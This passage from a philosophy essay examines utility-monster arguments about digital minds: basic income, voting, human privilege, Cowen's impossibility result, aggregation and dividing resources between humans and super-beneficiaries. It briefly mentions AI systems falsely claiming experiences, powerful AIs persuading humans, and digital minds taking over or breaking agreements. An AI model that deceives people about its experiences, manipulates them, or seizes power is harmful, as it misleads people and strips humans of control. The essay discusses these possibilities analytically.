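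Utilitarians have several reasons to hesitate that don't require them to change their theory. One is that humans may be useful. In the worked example, a person's ten units of food would give the monster 100 units of welfare but give her only 50. Utilitarians would still let her keep the food if her work produced more than five extra units of food for the monster. If the monster gained 1,000 units of welfare from each unit of food instead of 10, she would have to produce more than 9.95 extra units, almost as much as she eats. She would also have to outperform any machine that could use the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom think that competition could push wages down towards the cost of running a digital mind, which may be too little for a human to live on.

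Humans might also fight back, and a war could destroy more than the winners gained. That risk protects people only while they can do serious damage. Bostrom and Shulman think a race for overwhelming military dominance may be more likely than a destructive immediate attack, and that whoever wins the race could coerce others with little loss. They add that powerful AIs might easily persuade humans, leaving little resistance to overcome.

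We may also doubt whether the beings feel anything. In the worked example, the monster would gain 10,000 and the people would lose 5,000, so a utilitarian who maximizes expected welfare feeds the monster only if the chance that it has welfare is above 50%. Hoel reports that one way of estimating the chance that an AI system is conscious gives anything from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions. But if the monster would gain a million, even a 1% chance makes its expected gain 10,000, which is more than the people would lose. Doubt therefore protects humans less as the possible gain grows, even if the evidence stays the same.

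Research could strengthen the beings' claims, or it could show that they feel nothing and so, on a utilitarian view, have no claims. It might do neither, since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that the uncertainty may be permanent. A utilitarian has some reason to wait, because she couldn't bring humanity back after a mistake. But if the beings do have feelings, each year of waiting deprives them of a year of bliss.

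Software might also claim welfare it doesn't have. The median forecast in Caviola and Saad's survey was that, ten years after the first digital mind, 14% of AI systems built for conversation would systematically and falsely claim to have experiences. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes Anil Seth's concern that falsely attributing consciousness to AI would waste resources on its welfare. Rewarding false claims would also encourage companies to build more systems that make them. A reliable test for experience would solve this problem, but greater capability alone would not, because a more capable system might lie more convincingly.

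### Why rejecting utilitarianism is not enough

Someone who believes in rights can let humans keep their food whether or not those humans are useful or dangerous. As Shulman and Bostrom say, many theories of rights treat giving away our own possessions as admirable but optional, and giving away other people's as wrong.

David Mathers is less sure that such theories require so little. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, he mentions an argument that contractualism, which bases morality on principles nobody could reasonably reject, makes duties to help others as demanding as utilitarian ones. He guesses that these duties wouldn't require giving everything to super-beneficiaries, who are unlikely to die or suffer seriously without it.

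Shulman and Bostrom expect there to be economic pressure to delete digital minds whenever a newer edition would earn more on the same hardware. A mind that could have lived for centuries might live for only a few weeks. Anyone who thinks it a great misfortune, or very unfair, to die young when others live long has a reason to help such a mind. There could be very many of them.

People who reject utilitarianism often hold principles of equality, and these raise a further difficulty. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, begin with Rawls's view that a person is a being with a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that an AI system could have both without feeling anything, although they think no current system does. On Rawls's view, the state doesn't divide resources by how intensely citizens want them, so a monster would get no extra share for its enormous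 pleasures. But if there were a million artificial persons, each would be a citizen with its own claims.

### The basic income

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difficulty with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that many people propose as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. Imagine a town of 1,000 people with a fund of $73 million a year. A person needs $36,500 a year to survive, or $100 a day, while a digital mind needs only $100 a year. If everyone receives the same amount, the payments shrink as digital minds multiply:

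| Digital minds | Yearly payment to each person and each mind | Days a human can live on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $73,000 | 730 |
| 1,000 | $36,500 | 365 |
| 9,000 | $7,300 | 73 |
| 729,000 | $100 | 1 |

The fund could grow if digital minds worked and paid taxes. But payments would stay at $36,500 only if each new mind added 365 times its own living costs to the fund, which is unlikely if wages fall as Shulman and Bostrom expect.

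The town could instead pay according to benefit, counting a year of life as equally valuable whoever lives it. A hundred dollars keeps a digital mind alive for a year and a person alive for a day, so the town would pay the digital minds first. This is initially better for humans, because nine thousand digital minds need only $900,000, which leaves plenty for the people. The fund can keep everyone alive until there are 365,000 digital minds. After that, every 365 additional minds cost one person her year's income, and at 730,000 the humans get nothing. If digital minds could also benefit from money beyond what they need to survive, for instance by buying faster hardware, a few of them might use up the whole fund.

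Mathers objects that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled citizens benefits that others don't receive, and few people consider this unfair. The town could likewise pay each person $36,500 and each digital mind $100, because that is what they need. This answers the problem in the table well, but it fails once there are more than 365,000 digital minds, because the fund can no longer meet everyone's needs. A population of 9,000 reaches that size after just over five doublings.

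Mathers also notes that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will need fewer resources than humans. If they needed the same amount, the town would have no reason to put them first, although it could support only 1,000 of them alongside its people.

Any generous scheme therefore seems to need a limit on the number of claimants. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by imagining that people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Governments would surely issue permits, or require parents to set aside enough money for each child's upkeep. If we would accept those rules for ourselves, we can hardly call them unfair to digital minds that can reproduce as easily.

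### One vote each

If each human and each digital mind has one vote, the digital minds gain a majority once there are 1,001 of them. The people of the town have 10% of the votes when there are 9,000 digital minds and about 0.14% when there are 729,000. The new majority would control the basic income and property law, so it could enact the third degree of acceptance even if every human in town objected.

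Digital minds might not vote as a bloc, and many might sympathize with humans. But a rich candidate could copy a loyal supporter as many times as she could afford. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, we must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring people to share their vote with their copies. Someone who made 999 copies of herself would then have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy. This would remove the political advantage of copying, but a copy who had lived her own life for 20 years could fairly complain that she deserved a whole vote. Even the number of voters may be unclear. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that a system able to copy itself and merge the copies again may not consist of any definite number of persons.

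The law could also refuse digital minds the vote altogether, as it does with corporations. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that if corporations could vote, whoever controlled them would get several votes. That is a good reason to exclude software that obeys its owner, but a poor one to exclude Emma, an imaginary AI in Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) with a mind much like an adult human's. Emma is subject to the law but can't vote, own property or enter contracts of her own accord, and Bradley and Saad regard this as wrongful disenfranchisement. Letting her vote wouldn't threaten anyone's majority if she couldn't copy herself.

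### One enormous beneficiary or many ordinary ones

Mathers also accuses Shulman and Bostrom of confusing individuals with groups. They define a super-beneficiary by the efficiency of a single being, yet the first route they list is that digital minds can multiply quickly. If there are many digital minds, their combined welfare may be large, but it doesn't follow that any one of them is efficient, or that all of them together are. Mathers allows that the passage may be in the wrong section, and Shulman and Bostrom do distinguish mass-produced minds from exceptional individuals in their abstract.

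The distinction matters because some demands on humans depend on how many super-beneficiaries there are, and others on how efficiently they turn resources into welfare. Equal payments and equal votes depend only on numbers, so Nozick's monster would collect one basic income and cast one vote, however happy it was. A utilitarian claim to new energy or people's savings depends on efficiency. Suppose a billion digital minds each gained 4 units of welfare from a unit of food, and humans each gained 5. The digital minds' total welfare could be far greater than humanity's, but a utilitarian would not give them the humans' food, because humans would gain more from it.

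When the minds are both numerous and efficient, some defences against the monster fail. Suppose the 1,000 units of food in the worked example go to 200 digital minds, each with an ordinary welfare of 50, instead of to one monster at 10,000. A utilitarian sees no difference. A prioritarian who takes the square root of welfare scored the hundred people at 707 and the monster at 100, but she scores the digital minds at 1,414, so she now thinks the outcome is better if the people go without. The objection that a single creature gets everything no longer applies either. Caviola and Saad's participants expected something closer to this case than to Nozick's, with little of the welfare going to individuals far above the human level.

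### Arguments for a human privilege

Humans might claim a larger share than digital minds even where digital minds have equal moral status and would gain more. One argument for this appeals to community, as Williams did when he defended loyalty to humans. States are similarly more generous, in general, to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners who would benefit more. But digital minds could become part of our communities too. Shulman and Bostrom imagine them as administrators, advisers, factory workers and personal assistants. We might have closer ties to them than to humans on the other side of the world, in which case the argument would favour some digital minds over some humans.

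Another argument appeals to bargaining power. On some contractarian theories, a just division is one that the parties would agree to, given what each can offer or withhold, so humans are entitled to a large share if they are powerful when they negotiate. Shulman and Bostrom say that this approaches "might makes right" and gives no guidance to people who want to help the weak. It would also give humans very little once digital minds were stronger. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise a similar worry about Rawls, who assumed that people have reason to cooperate fairly because they are roughly equal in power and need each other. Humans and artificial persons may be neither roughly equal in power nor dependent on each other.

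Property is a more promising basis, because people who have built or bought something have a claim to it that doesn't depend on their species. That claim protects what humans already own but doesn't entitle them to a share of anything unclaimed. The same principle supports property rights for digital minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting them own things, make contracts and sue humans for harm, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over. Digital workers who think thousands of times faster than we do might lawfully buy most of what humans own.

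Before we accept any human privilege, Shulman and Bostrom want us to consider the discredited doctrines that people once used to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. They ask whether discriminating between humans and digital minds would be like believing in racial supremacy. They accept that a very different mind may call for different treatment, but this doesn't justify treating a digital replica of a human brain worse than the original, or neglecting a being whose needs are greater than ours.

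Bostrom and Shulman propose testing a rule by asking whether we would accept it for humans in the same situation. A limit on copying passes the test, because we would want one if humans could copy themselves. A rule that gives humans more just because they are human fails it. They add that equal moral status does not always mean equal treatment. For example, a hospital may give a scarce treatment to the younger patient because she will benefit more, but that reason would usually favour the digital mind over the human.

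The comparison with racism is strong when humans want to keep digital minds out of the courts or make them work without consent, but it seems weaker when humans want only enough to live on. People who lost racial privileges did not have to starve, whereas the people in the imaginary town would starve on equal payments. Shulman and Bostrom themselves observe that we think it acceptable to protect minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

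Some lawmakers are already considering a much broader privilege. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen US states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny legal personhood to AI systems in advance. Such a rule would exclude Emma and the candidate's thousand copied supporters. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median probability of 70% that, ten years after the first digital mind, at least 10,000 such minds would be consistently asking for civil rights. The experts expected about 30% of citizens to agree with these minds.

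## Whether a moral theory can accept the claims only in part

One way to accept the monster's claims only in part is to refuse some of the four degrees outright, as someone does if she would let super-beneficiaries have the crate on the beach but would keep her own food. Another is to accept all four but only up to a limit, for instance by agreeing that people should die only if the monster gains a hundred times what they lose. The second position is much harder to defend, though both sound moderate.

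### Cowen's result

An impossibility result explains why. The economist Tyler Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, considers theories that judge outcomes by weighing welfare against other values, such as culture and dignity. He argues that no such theory can meet all four of these conditions:

1. The theory can rank any two outcomes.
2. More total welfare makes an outcome better in at least one respect.
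3. No single value can outweigh all the others just because there is enough of it.
4. Large extra amounts of a value never come to count for almost nothing.

The third and fourth conditions conflict. In the worked example, either the hundred people keep their food, or the monster eats it and they die. A theory might score the first outcome higher because it counts the killings as bad in themselves, on top of the lost welfare. But if the monster in the second outcome becomes happier by a million units of welfare at a time, and nothing else changes, that outcome's score rises each time, because welfare counts for something. Either the score eventually overtakes the first outcome's, or it keeps rising below a ceiling, as the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 keeps rising below 1. If there is a ceiling, the amount that each extra million units adds to the score must shrink towards zero.

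So either enough welfare outweighs everything else, which is swamping, or extra welfare becomes almost worthless. Cowen's name for swamping is "value dictatorship".

The argument assumes that a theory can give each outcome a single number. A theory can avoid both results if it gives one consideration absolute priority, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. Extra welfare then keeps its full value whenever two outcomes tie on the first consideration, but no amount of it can make up for a loss there. Cowen's fourth condition excludes such theories, because he reads it as requiring that enough welfare can always make up for a small loss of something else.

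Cowen thinks his result makes counterexamples less decisive, because every theory of this type will face some. That helps the utilitarian a little, since the monster alone cannot refute her view. But Cowen does not conclude that we should become utilitarians, and he warns against defending a view merely by showing that all its rivals have strange implications.

### McLaughlin on stopping partway

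McLaughlin's *The train to crazy town* uses the result to challenge people who accept some utilitarian conclusions and refuse others. The main target is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has. Its members think that scale keeps mattering however large the numbers become, but most of them also don't want welfare to override everything else. If Cowen is right, no theory that ranks all options can satisfy both views. The title compares utilitarian reasoning to a train whose stops get stranger and stranger, and McLaughlin suspects that passengers can't get off partway. The later conclusions need no new premises, so there may be no principle for accepting one strange conclusion and refusing the next.

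McLaughlin's argument seems right about amounts. Someone who agrees that one person should die for a gain of 10,000 has no obvious reason to deny that a hundred should die for a gain of a million. But the step from the crate to people's own food introduces a new premise, that taking something from its owner is no worse than failing to give it. Someone can reject that premise without setting a numerical limit. The argument is therefore a serious problem for people who accept a degree up to a limit, but much less of one for people who refuse a degree outright.

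### Weights, thresholds and permissions

The simplest way to limit the monster's claims is to give extra weight to human losses. If we multiply them by M, the hundred people's loss counts as 5,000M, and the monster gets the food only if it gains more than 5M units of welfare from each unit of food. With no extra weight, this threshold is 5. With M = 3 it is 15, so the monster in the worked example, which gains 10 per unit, gets no food, but a monster that gains 16 per unit still gets all of it.

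Whatever weight we choose, we can imagine a monster happy enough to overcome it. In a later paper, *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion*, Cowen (2001) objects to arguments that pick a number after seeing how large it has to be. He compares them with Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should believe in God because heaven would be so good. However small the chance that God exists, some finite value of heaven makes belief the better bet. Cowen suggests that we fix in advance the largest population we are willing to consider. We could set a similar limit for monsters. If we were confident that no being could gain more than 100 units of welfare from a unit of food, any M above 20 would protect the people completely.

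Multiplying the weight of human lives by some factor M is a reasonable way to set a policy, but whether it protects humans depends on what engineers can build. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, digital minds get 120 times as much life as humans from the same energy, so M would have to exceed 120 for humans to keep the energy. A weight that high is hard to defend because it implies that we should let 119 minds die, each with a life as good as ours, to save one human.

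Rights can work in much the same way. Many people think a right not to be killed can be overridden when enough is at stake. Suppose nobody may take a person's food unless the monster would gain at least 20 times what she loses. She loses 50, so the monster must gain 1,000 from her ten units, or 100 from each, which is the same tipping point as with M = 20. The threshold could instead be a fixed total, such as a gain of a million. But if the monster gains 2,000 from each unit of food, it gains 20,000 from one person's share, so the rule would oddly forbid killing one person and permit killing fifty together.

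The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Mogensen cites in *Staking Our Future*, proposed a permission to favour oneself instead of a right. If each person may count her own loss M times, she may keep her food as long as the monster gains no more than 5M from each unit. The tipping point is the same again, but the permission protects her less than a right would, because it covers only her own choices. A stranger with nothing to lose can't use it to justify leaving the monster unfed, so he ought to take her food by force, even though she may try to keep it.

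Mulgan (1997), in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, argues for a permission that does not grow in proportion to the losses involved. Whether the monster's gains could override such a permission depends on its exact form. No gain could override a permission for each person to keep whatever she needs to live, no matter what others would gain, but if the permission only replaced M with a more complicated formula, large enough gains would still override it at some different threshold.

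### Rights that never yield

In a reply to a comment on the essay, McLaughlin says a prohibition on killing escapes swamping only if its weight is infinite, not just extremely large. If people have an absolute right not to be killed for their food, the hundred people will still be alive whether the monster gains 10, 10,000 or 10 billion from each unit.

Treating each death as infinitely bad has different results from giving infinite weight to a rule about what people may do to each other. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, considers the first idea. On this view, two deaths are no worse than one, because twice infinity is still infinity, and no number of people with slightly lesser injuries could outweigh a single death. The rule avoids both results. It forbids killing the hundred for the monster, but still lets a doctor who can save either one patient or five save the five.

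McLaughlin doubts that plausible absolute rights would help a mostly utilitarian theory much. They deal well with cases such as a surgeon who kills one patient to give organs to five others, where a separate principle about killing seems to apply. They don't help when the monster can benefit without anyone violating anyone's rights. The monster would still get the crate, the next crate, and all the energy and materials that nobody owns yet. Someone who relies on rights alone therefore rejects the fourth degree, and perhaps the third, but sets no limit on the second.

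She might be content with that position, which is consistent even if she agrees that the outcome would be better if the monster ate everyone's food. If she isn't, she needs a second principle for unowned resources, such as equal shares. Like the basic income, that would stop a single monster but not a population of digital minds that keeps doubling.

### Limits on how much welfare counts

Another way to limit the monster's claims is to cap how much of its welfare counts. Suppose we count no more than 4,000 units for any one being. The monster reaches the cap after eating 400 units of food, and 40 people die. More food would add nothing that counts, so the other 60 people keep theirs. Making the monster happier can't get around this limit. If it gained 100 units of welfare from each unit of food, it would reach the cap after 40 units of food, and only four people would die.

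The cap fails when there are more monsters:

| Monsters | Food they take | People who die | Welfare that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 40 | 7,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 80 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

Lowering the cap on how much welfare counts for each individual only raises the number of monsters needed to take all the food. Suppose welfare above 50, the level of a well-fed human, doesn't count. Each monster needs five units of food to reach that level, half of what a human needs, so 200 monsters take everything. Stroppa's asymptotic prioritarianism, in which the importance of welfare within one life gradually approaches a limit, faces the same difficulty. If the monsters are software, someone could get round either limit by making more copies.

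A cap on each being's welfare also fits badly with other intuitions. In what Cowen calls the Paradox of the Chairs, a very large population that already lives well receives a windfall. It can make twenty million people fantastically happy, or it can make everybody's chair very slightly more comfortable, which adds more welfare in total. People who prefer to help the twenty million think that tiny gains spread widely should not outweigh large gains within a life. A cap gives no weight to some of those large gains.

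We could instead cap the total, counting no more than 6,000 units of welfare altogether. The cap alone protects no one, because once twenty people have died, the total is at 6,000, and killing the other eighty makes the outcome neither better nor worse. The cap helps only if the theory also counts something else, such as 20 points for every person whom nobody has killed. The first twenty deaths still improve the outcome, because each adds 50 units of welfare and subtracts 20 points. Each further death subtracts 20 points and adds nothing, so the other eighty people survive, however many monsters arrive.

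On this view, as Cowen objects, adding another normal, happy life eventually stops making the world better, or improves it by an amount that approaches zero. How much value our own lives have then depends on how many other people there are. If a distant planet already contained 6,000 units of welfare, the happiness of the hundred people in the example would add nothing to the world's value, even if they had never heard of the planet.

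Steuwer points out a related problem with limits on value. If the value of sparing people a severe disability levels off, then for some large number n it is better to spare n people the disability and one other person a headache than to spare n + 1 people the disability, which hardly anyone would believe. A cap on the total is stable, but accepting one means giving up the idea that everyone's welfare matters however many people there are, and that idea is a large part of utilitarianism's appeal.

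### Comparing claims one pair at a time

Some philosophers reject the idea that we should just add up what everyone stands to gain. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) introduces their view with two choices. In the first, we can save either one person from death or many people from paralysis. In the second, we can save either one person from death or many people from a mild headache. Many of us think that enough cases of paralysis would outweigh the death, but that no number of headaches would. T. M. Scanlon and Frances Kamm explain this by comparing one person's claim with another's. On their account, a lesser harm counts against a greater one only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to it, and a headache is not relevant to a death.

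Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64% gave this pair of answers, and only 4% thought that enough cases of either paraplegia or headaches could outweigh the death. He accepts that the sample isn't representative.

Voorhoeve also offers a test of relevance. When someone must choose between meeting her own claim and meeting a stranger's stronger one, her claim is relevant if she is permitted to put herself first. For example, she may use her own resources to avoid becoming paraplegic even if a stranger then dies of an illness she could have cured, but she may not let him die to avoid a headache. After discarding the irrelevant claims, we add up the rest according to their strength and do whatever satisfies the larger sum.

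This protects one person with a great deal at stake from a crowd of people who each have very little at stake. But in Nozick's case, the monster is the one with a great deal at stake. Voorhoeve measures the strength of a claim by how much its holder would gain and how badly off she would be otherwise. The unfed monster and a person who has starved are both at 0, but the monster gains 10,000 where a person gains 50, so the monster has by far the strongest claim.

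Suppose for simplicity that all the food must go either to the monster or to the people. If the people's claims are relevant, we add them up, and the monster's claim to 10,000 units of welfare outweighs their combined claim to 5,000 unless we give enough priority to lower levels of welfare. The people fare worse if their claims are irrelevant. Suppose a claim is irrelevant when it is less than a hundredth as strong as the strongest one. Each person's claim to 50 units is only 1/200 as strong as the monster's, so no number of people could outweigh it. A million people would have to starve, losing 50 million units between them, so that the monster could gain 10,000, whereas even a utilitarian would save the people.

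*Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster* makes this objection with the example of a creature that lives for a trillion years and has slightly blurry vision for a few minutes each morning. A doctor can either cure its eyes or spare another patient several days of torture. If we add up the harm within each life, the creature has the stronger claim. If the creature lives a hundred times longer, the patient's claim may become irrelevant. In that case, the doctor should cure the creature's eyes even if infinitely many people face the torture.

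The essay considers two main repairs. The first compares moments instead of whole lives, so that a blurry morning is compared with a day of torture. This works against a creature whose claim is strong only because it lives so long, but not against one whose pleasures are enormously intense. The second holds that some harms are too serious to ever be irrelevant. If death is one of them, the people's claims always count, and we are back to adding 5,000 and comparing it with 10,000. Voorhoeve's own test probably has the same effect, since a person may surely refuse to die for a stranger's bliss.

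Steuwer suggests a more promising change, which is to stop measuring claims by welfare. He borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a woman cares more about playing all of Beethoven's sonatas than about eating properly. We still have more reason to help her get food than learn the sonatas. If claims depend on how urgent a need is, a starving person has a stronger claim than a monster that wants bliss, however much happier the bliss would make it. The monster could still have the crate, because it would bring the people only a little comfort.

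Making the monster happier does not change this position's verdict, and neither does adding more monsters if a wish for bliss is irrelevant when it competes with a claim to life. The position gives people much less protection against digital minds that will die without resources. Steuwer balances relevant claims against each other one by one, starting with the strongest. If a hundred people and two hundred digital minds have equal claims to life, a hundred of the minds' claims balance the people's, and the remaining hundred decide the outcome in the minds' favor.

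Comparing claims in pairs also faces a more general difficulty, which Tomlin calls the anchoring problem. Suppose a claim counts only if it is relevant to the strongest claim overall, whichever side that is on. One group contains a hundred people with mild impairments, and the other contains ten people with severe impairments. If ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one, we should help the hundred. Now suppose a dying person joins the hundred. Mild impairments are irrelevant to a death, so the hundred no longer count, and ten severe impairments may well outweigh one death. We would then abandon the larger group because someone in greater need had joined it. We can avoid this result by comparing each claim only with the strongest claim on the opposite side, but identical claims can then count on one side and not on the other.

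Steuwer combines the two tests to avoid both problems. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* replies to a further objection by Joe Horton. It accepts as unavoidable the strange result that we might be right to help one group instead of another in each of two separate choices, yet have to reverse the decision when we face both together.

### Options that cannot be compared

The remaining way out of Cowen's result is to deny that we can rank every pair of outcomes. McLaughlin prefers this option and is a little over 60% confident that something like it is correct. On this view, welfare, rights and loyalty are valuable in different ways, and no common scale covers them all. As the monster gets happier, the two outcomes eventually become incomparable, so welfare keeps its importance without ever overwhelming the other values. This view also requires giving up Harsanyi's first axiom, which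 says that any two prospects are comparable.

In the 1996 paper, Cowen calls the move "a surrender, not a solution". He points out that the repugnant conclusion repels us only because we assumed we could compare the two populations. His later proposal to fix a maximum population is close to McLaughlin's, and McLaughlin quotes him as telling the philosopher William MacAskill that utilitarianism may work only at a middling scale. On this view, we can use it to judge whether rent control or a tariff does good, but not to decide how to live our own lives or what to think about infinite populations. Utilitarianism could then handle the case of the crate, but not that of a being millions of times happier than we are.

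McLaughlin admits that no principle fixes where comparison breaks down, but borrows Bernard Williams's reply that it can be reasonable to insist on a line somewhere even if no particular place for it is special. That seems fair, since we set the voting age in the same way.

A more serious problem, which strict person-affecting views share, is that incomparability removes the duty to feed the hundred people to the monster but also implies that a government that did so would not make the world worse. To forbid it, we still need a right, and an absolute right would protect the people whether or not we could compare the outcomes. Incomparability is more useful for choices that rights do not cover, such as how to divide unowned resources. There it removes the duty to give everything to the monster, but it doesn't determine how much to give, and McLaughlin thinks people have to settle that by judgement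 in each case.

### What the stable positions cost

Weights, rights that can yield, proportional permissions and caps on individuals all lead back to accepting the monster's claims in full if it becomes happy enough or has enough copies. Absolute rights, urgent needs, caps on the total and incomparability avoid this result. Chappell's monster, which starts out in agony, is a good test of absolute rights and urgent needs because many people want its claims to succeed.

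An absolute right to property fails this test badly. In the version of the example where each person has two units of food to spare, it would forbid anyone to take them, even to end centuries of agony. A right to keep only what one needs to live is much easier to accept. Under that right, the monster gets everyone's surplus, and people keep the rest however much it suffers. This still means letting a being suffer without limit to save one ordinary life, which Chappell would find hard to justify.

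The appeal to urgent needs favours this monster, perhaps too strongly, since centuries of agony are surely more urgent than an ordinary death. If they are so much more urgent that deaths become irrelevant, any number of people should die to relieve one monster. If deaths remain relevant, the hundred people's claims count together against the monster's single claim and may outweigh it. The view can't settle the case without a judgement about whether deaths are relevant, which is hard to make when nobody has experienced such suffering.

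The clearest limit may therefore be that people keep what they need to live. A theory with this limit accepts the monster's claims to the crate and to people's surplus, but rejects its claim to their lives, however much the monster would gain. The limit protects only people who already exist, though, so humanity could still die out because people had too little left to raise children.

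## Whether a division of resources between humans and super-beneficiaries would last

A right to keep what one needs to live protects existing people, while a permanent share of the world's resources would also provide for their descendants. Shulman and Bostrom think humans could have a very comfortable share with almost no loss to super-beneficiaries. Both sides would therefore have reason to agree to this, but the stronger side's reason to keep the agreement is less clear.

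### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all the resources of a civilisation with mature technology. In the table, 100 is the best possible score from each standpoint.

| Policy | Score for a totalist | Score from an ordinary human standpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything to humans | close to 0 | 100 |
| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | 100 | 0 |
| C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | about 99.99 | 90 or more |

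The low scores for A and B assume that super-beneficiaries are vastly more efficient than humans and that humans with nothing would die out.

C scores so well only if the total is enormous. In the worked example, 0.01% of the 1,000 units of food is a tenth of a unit, a hundredth of what one person needs to live. That share could feed all hundred people only if the total were at least 10 million units. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the world many orders of magnitude richer than it is now, so a total that large may eventually be realistic. But a society that adopted C too early would starve its humans. Their share would have to start much larger and shrink as the total grew.

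A totalist's score also has to rise in proportion to resources, which is plausible if twice the resources can support twice as many good lives. For humans, the first 0.01% must be worth at least nine times as much as all the rest. Mathers complains that no clear argument is given for this claim, and whether it holds depends heavily on how human welfare grows with resources. If welfare grew in proportion to resources, C would score only 0.01 for humans, and if it grew with their square root, C would score 1. Welfare might instead grow by the same amount with every tenfold increase in resources. If the total were 10²⁰ times what humans need for a bare existence, counted as zero welfare, policy A would give humans twenty tenfold increases and C would give them sixteen, so C would score 80. A score of 90 requires human welfare to level off even faster, as it would if Chappell is right that there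 is a limit to how well off anyone can be.

Humans may be able to use far more than 0.01% of resources. Mathers notes that Bostrom himself suggested this in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, because a rich civilisation might invent expensive ways for humans to reach very high well-being. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the Better Futures series from the research organisation Forethought, describe selfish wants that never level off, such as valuing 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or wanting to own as many galaxies as possible. They also estimate that billionaires give only about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year to philanthropy, although another dollar would add little to their comfort. This is weak evidence that very rich humans might still want some of the other 99.99%.

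Although policy C is a good trade for people who care how humans live, it is a bad one for people who care who is in charge. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might seem empty of what we care about today, even if nothing in it was morally offensive. People who hold this view would see C as giving up nearly the whole future. The thread contrasts them with people who think a great future must be radically different from humanity today, and suggests that the two groups might be able to trade.

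### What the human share costs in lives

Suppose the resources could support 10²⁰ good lives. The human share in C could then have supported 10¹⁶ of them, more than a million for every human alive today. To a totalist, C is 99.99% as good as B, but it is also worse by 10¹⁶ good lives. She would readily give up those lives to avoid a serious risk of getting nothing. Without such a risk, she has as much reason to want them as she would if no other lives were at stake.

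Any particular share is also hard to defend. If humans received a hundredth as much, or 0.0001%, they might still live very well, and there would be room for another 9.9 × 10¹⁵ good lives. The same argument would then apply to each smaller share until humans had only the minimum they needed, and a totalist would object to that too.

### Before and after the agreement

Shulman and Bostrom separate the appeal of agreeing to a compromise in advance from the problem of stopping one side from later overriding the other's interests. Suppose totalists and people loyal to humanity are about to compete for control of everything, and each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0. If the totalists' chance of winning is p, the contest is worth 100p to them and 100(1 − p) to the loyalists. The totalists prefer the division C unless p is above 99.99%, and the loyalists prefer it unless p is below 10%.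 If p is between 10% and 99.99%, both sides should agree to divide, even if the contest would do no damage.

If the totalists became so powerful that they were certain to win, keeping the agreement would give them 99.99 and breaking it would give them 100. The agreement was a form of insurance, and they would no longer need it. Totalism only ranks outcomes, so a totalist can also believe in keeping promises, and one who does would still honour the agreement. A utilitarian would honour it only if breaking it had bad enough consequences, for instance if other groups then refused to deal with her. But 10¹⁶ lives would outweigh a great deal of damage to her reputation. Most of the super-beneficiaries might not have promised anything, since they would come into existence after the agreement.

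Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a similar division in which most people turn the Milky Way into a utopia by common-sense standards, while a smaller group of total utilitarians takes all the other galaxies we can reach. Each group gets a future very close to the best it could have. Distance might make the human part harder to seize, but the motive to seize it would remain, since the Milky Way could hold an enormous number of super-beneficiaries.

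Such trades are also vulnerable to threats and extortion, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think could cancel the gains or leave things worse. Totalists seem especially exposed, because anyone able to build super-beneficiaries could probably also build minds that suffer just as efficiently, and could threaten to do so. Shulman and Bostrom want any consensus to include measures against producing misery efficiently, even if they leave humans somewhat worse off. These measures should be easier to maintain than the humans' share of resources, because humans can thrive without creating minds that suffer and totalists want to avoid creating them.

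A division can also shift without anyone violating it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with impartial and altruistic views are likely to save more, so the wealth they control grows faster. If humans' wealth grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than everyone else's, their share would fall to a tenth of its original size in about 230 years. Humans might be richer than ever in absolute terms, but they would have less power to defend what they owned.

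### Dividing because totalism may be false

Even a totalist who has no need to bargain may doubt that totalism is true. Philosophers disagree about how she should act on her credences (degrees of confidence) in conflicting moral views.

The most popular proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts and choose the option with the highest expected value, using our credences in moral views as the probabilities. Greaves and Ord (2017) show in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that when populations are large, this often means doing what the total view recommends, even if we think that view is very probably false. In one example, humanity can settle 100,000 planets if people on Earth accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. Measured in years of life at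 current quality for Earth's whole population, the loss is 10 and the gain is 100,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 × 0.5, or a billion. A credence in the total view of just over 1 in 100 million is then enough to outweigh a view that counts only existing people.

The hundred people in the worked example have more protection if we have a credence of 1% in totalism and 99% in a view that counts only humans. Both views count human losses, but only totalism counts the monster's gains, so human losses get 100 times as much weight relative to those gains. The monster then gets all the food only if it gains more than 500 from each unit, though a large enough gain would still outweigh all the human losses.

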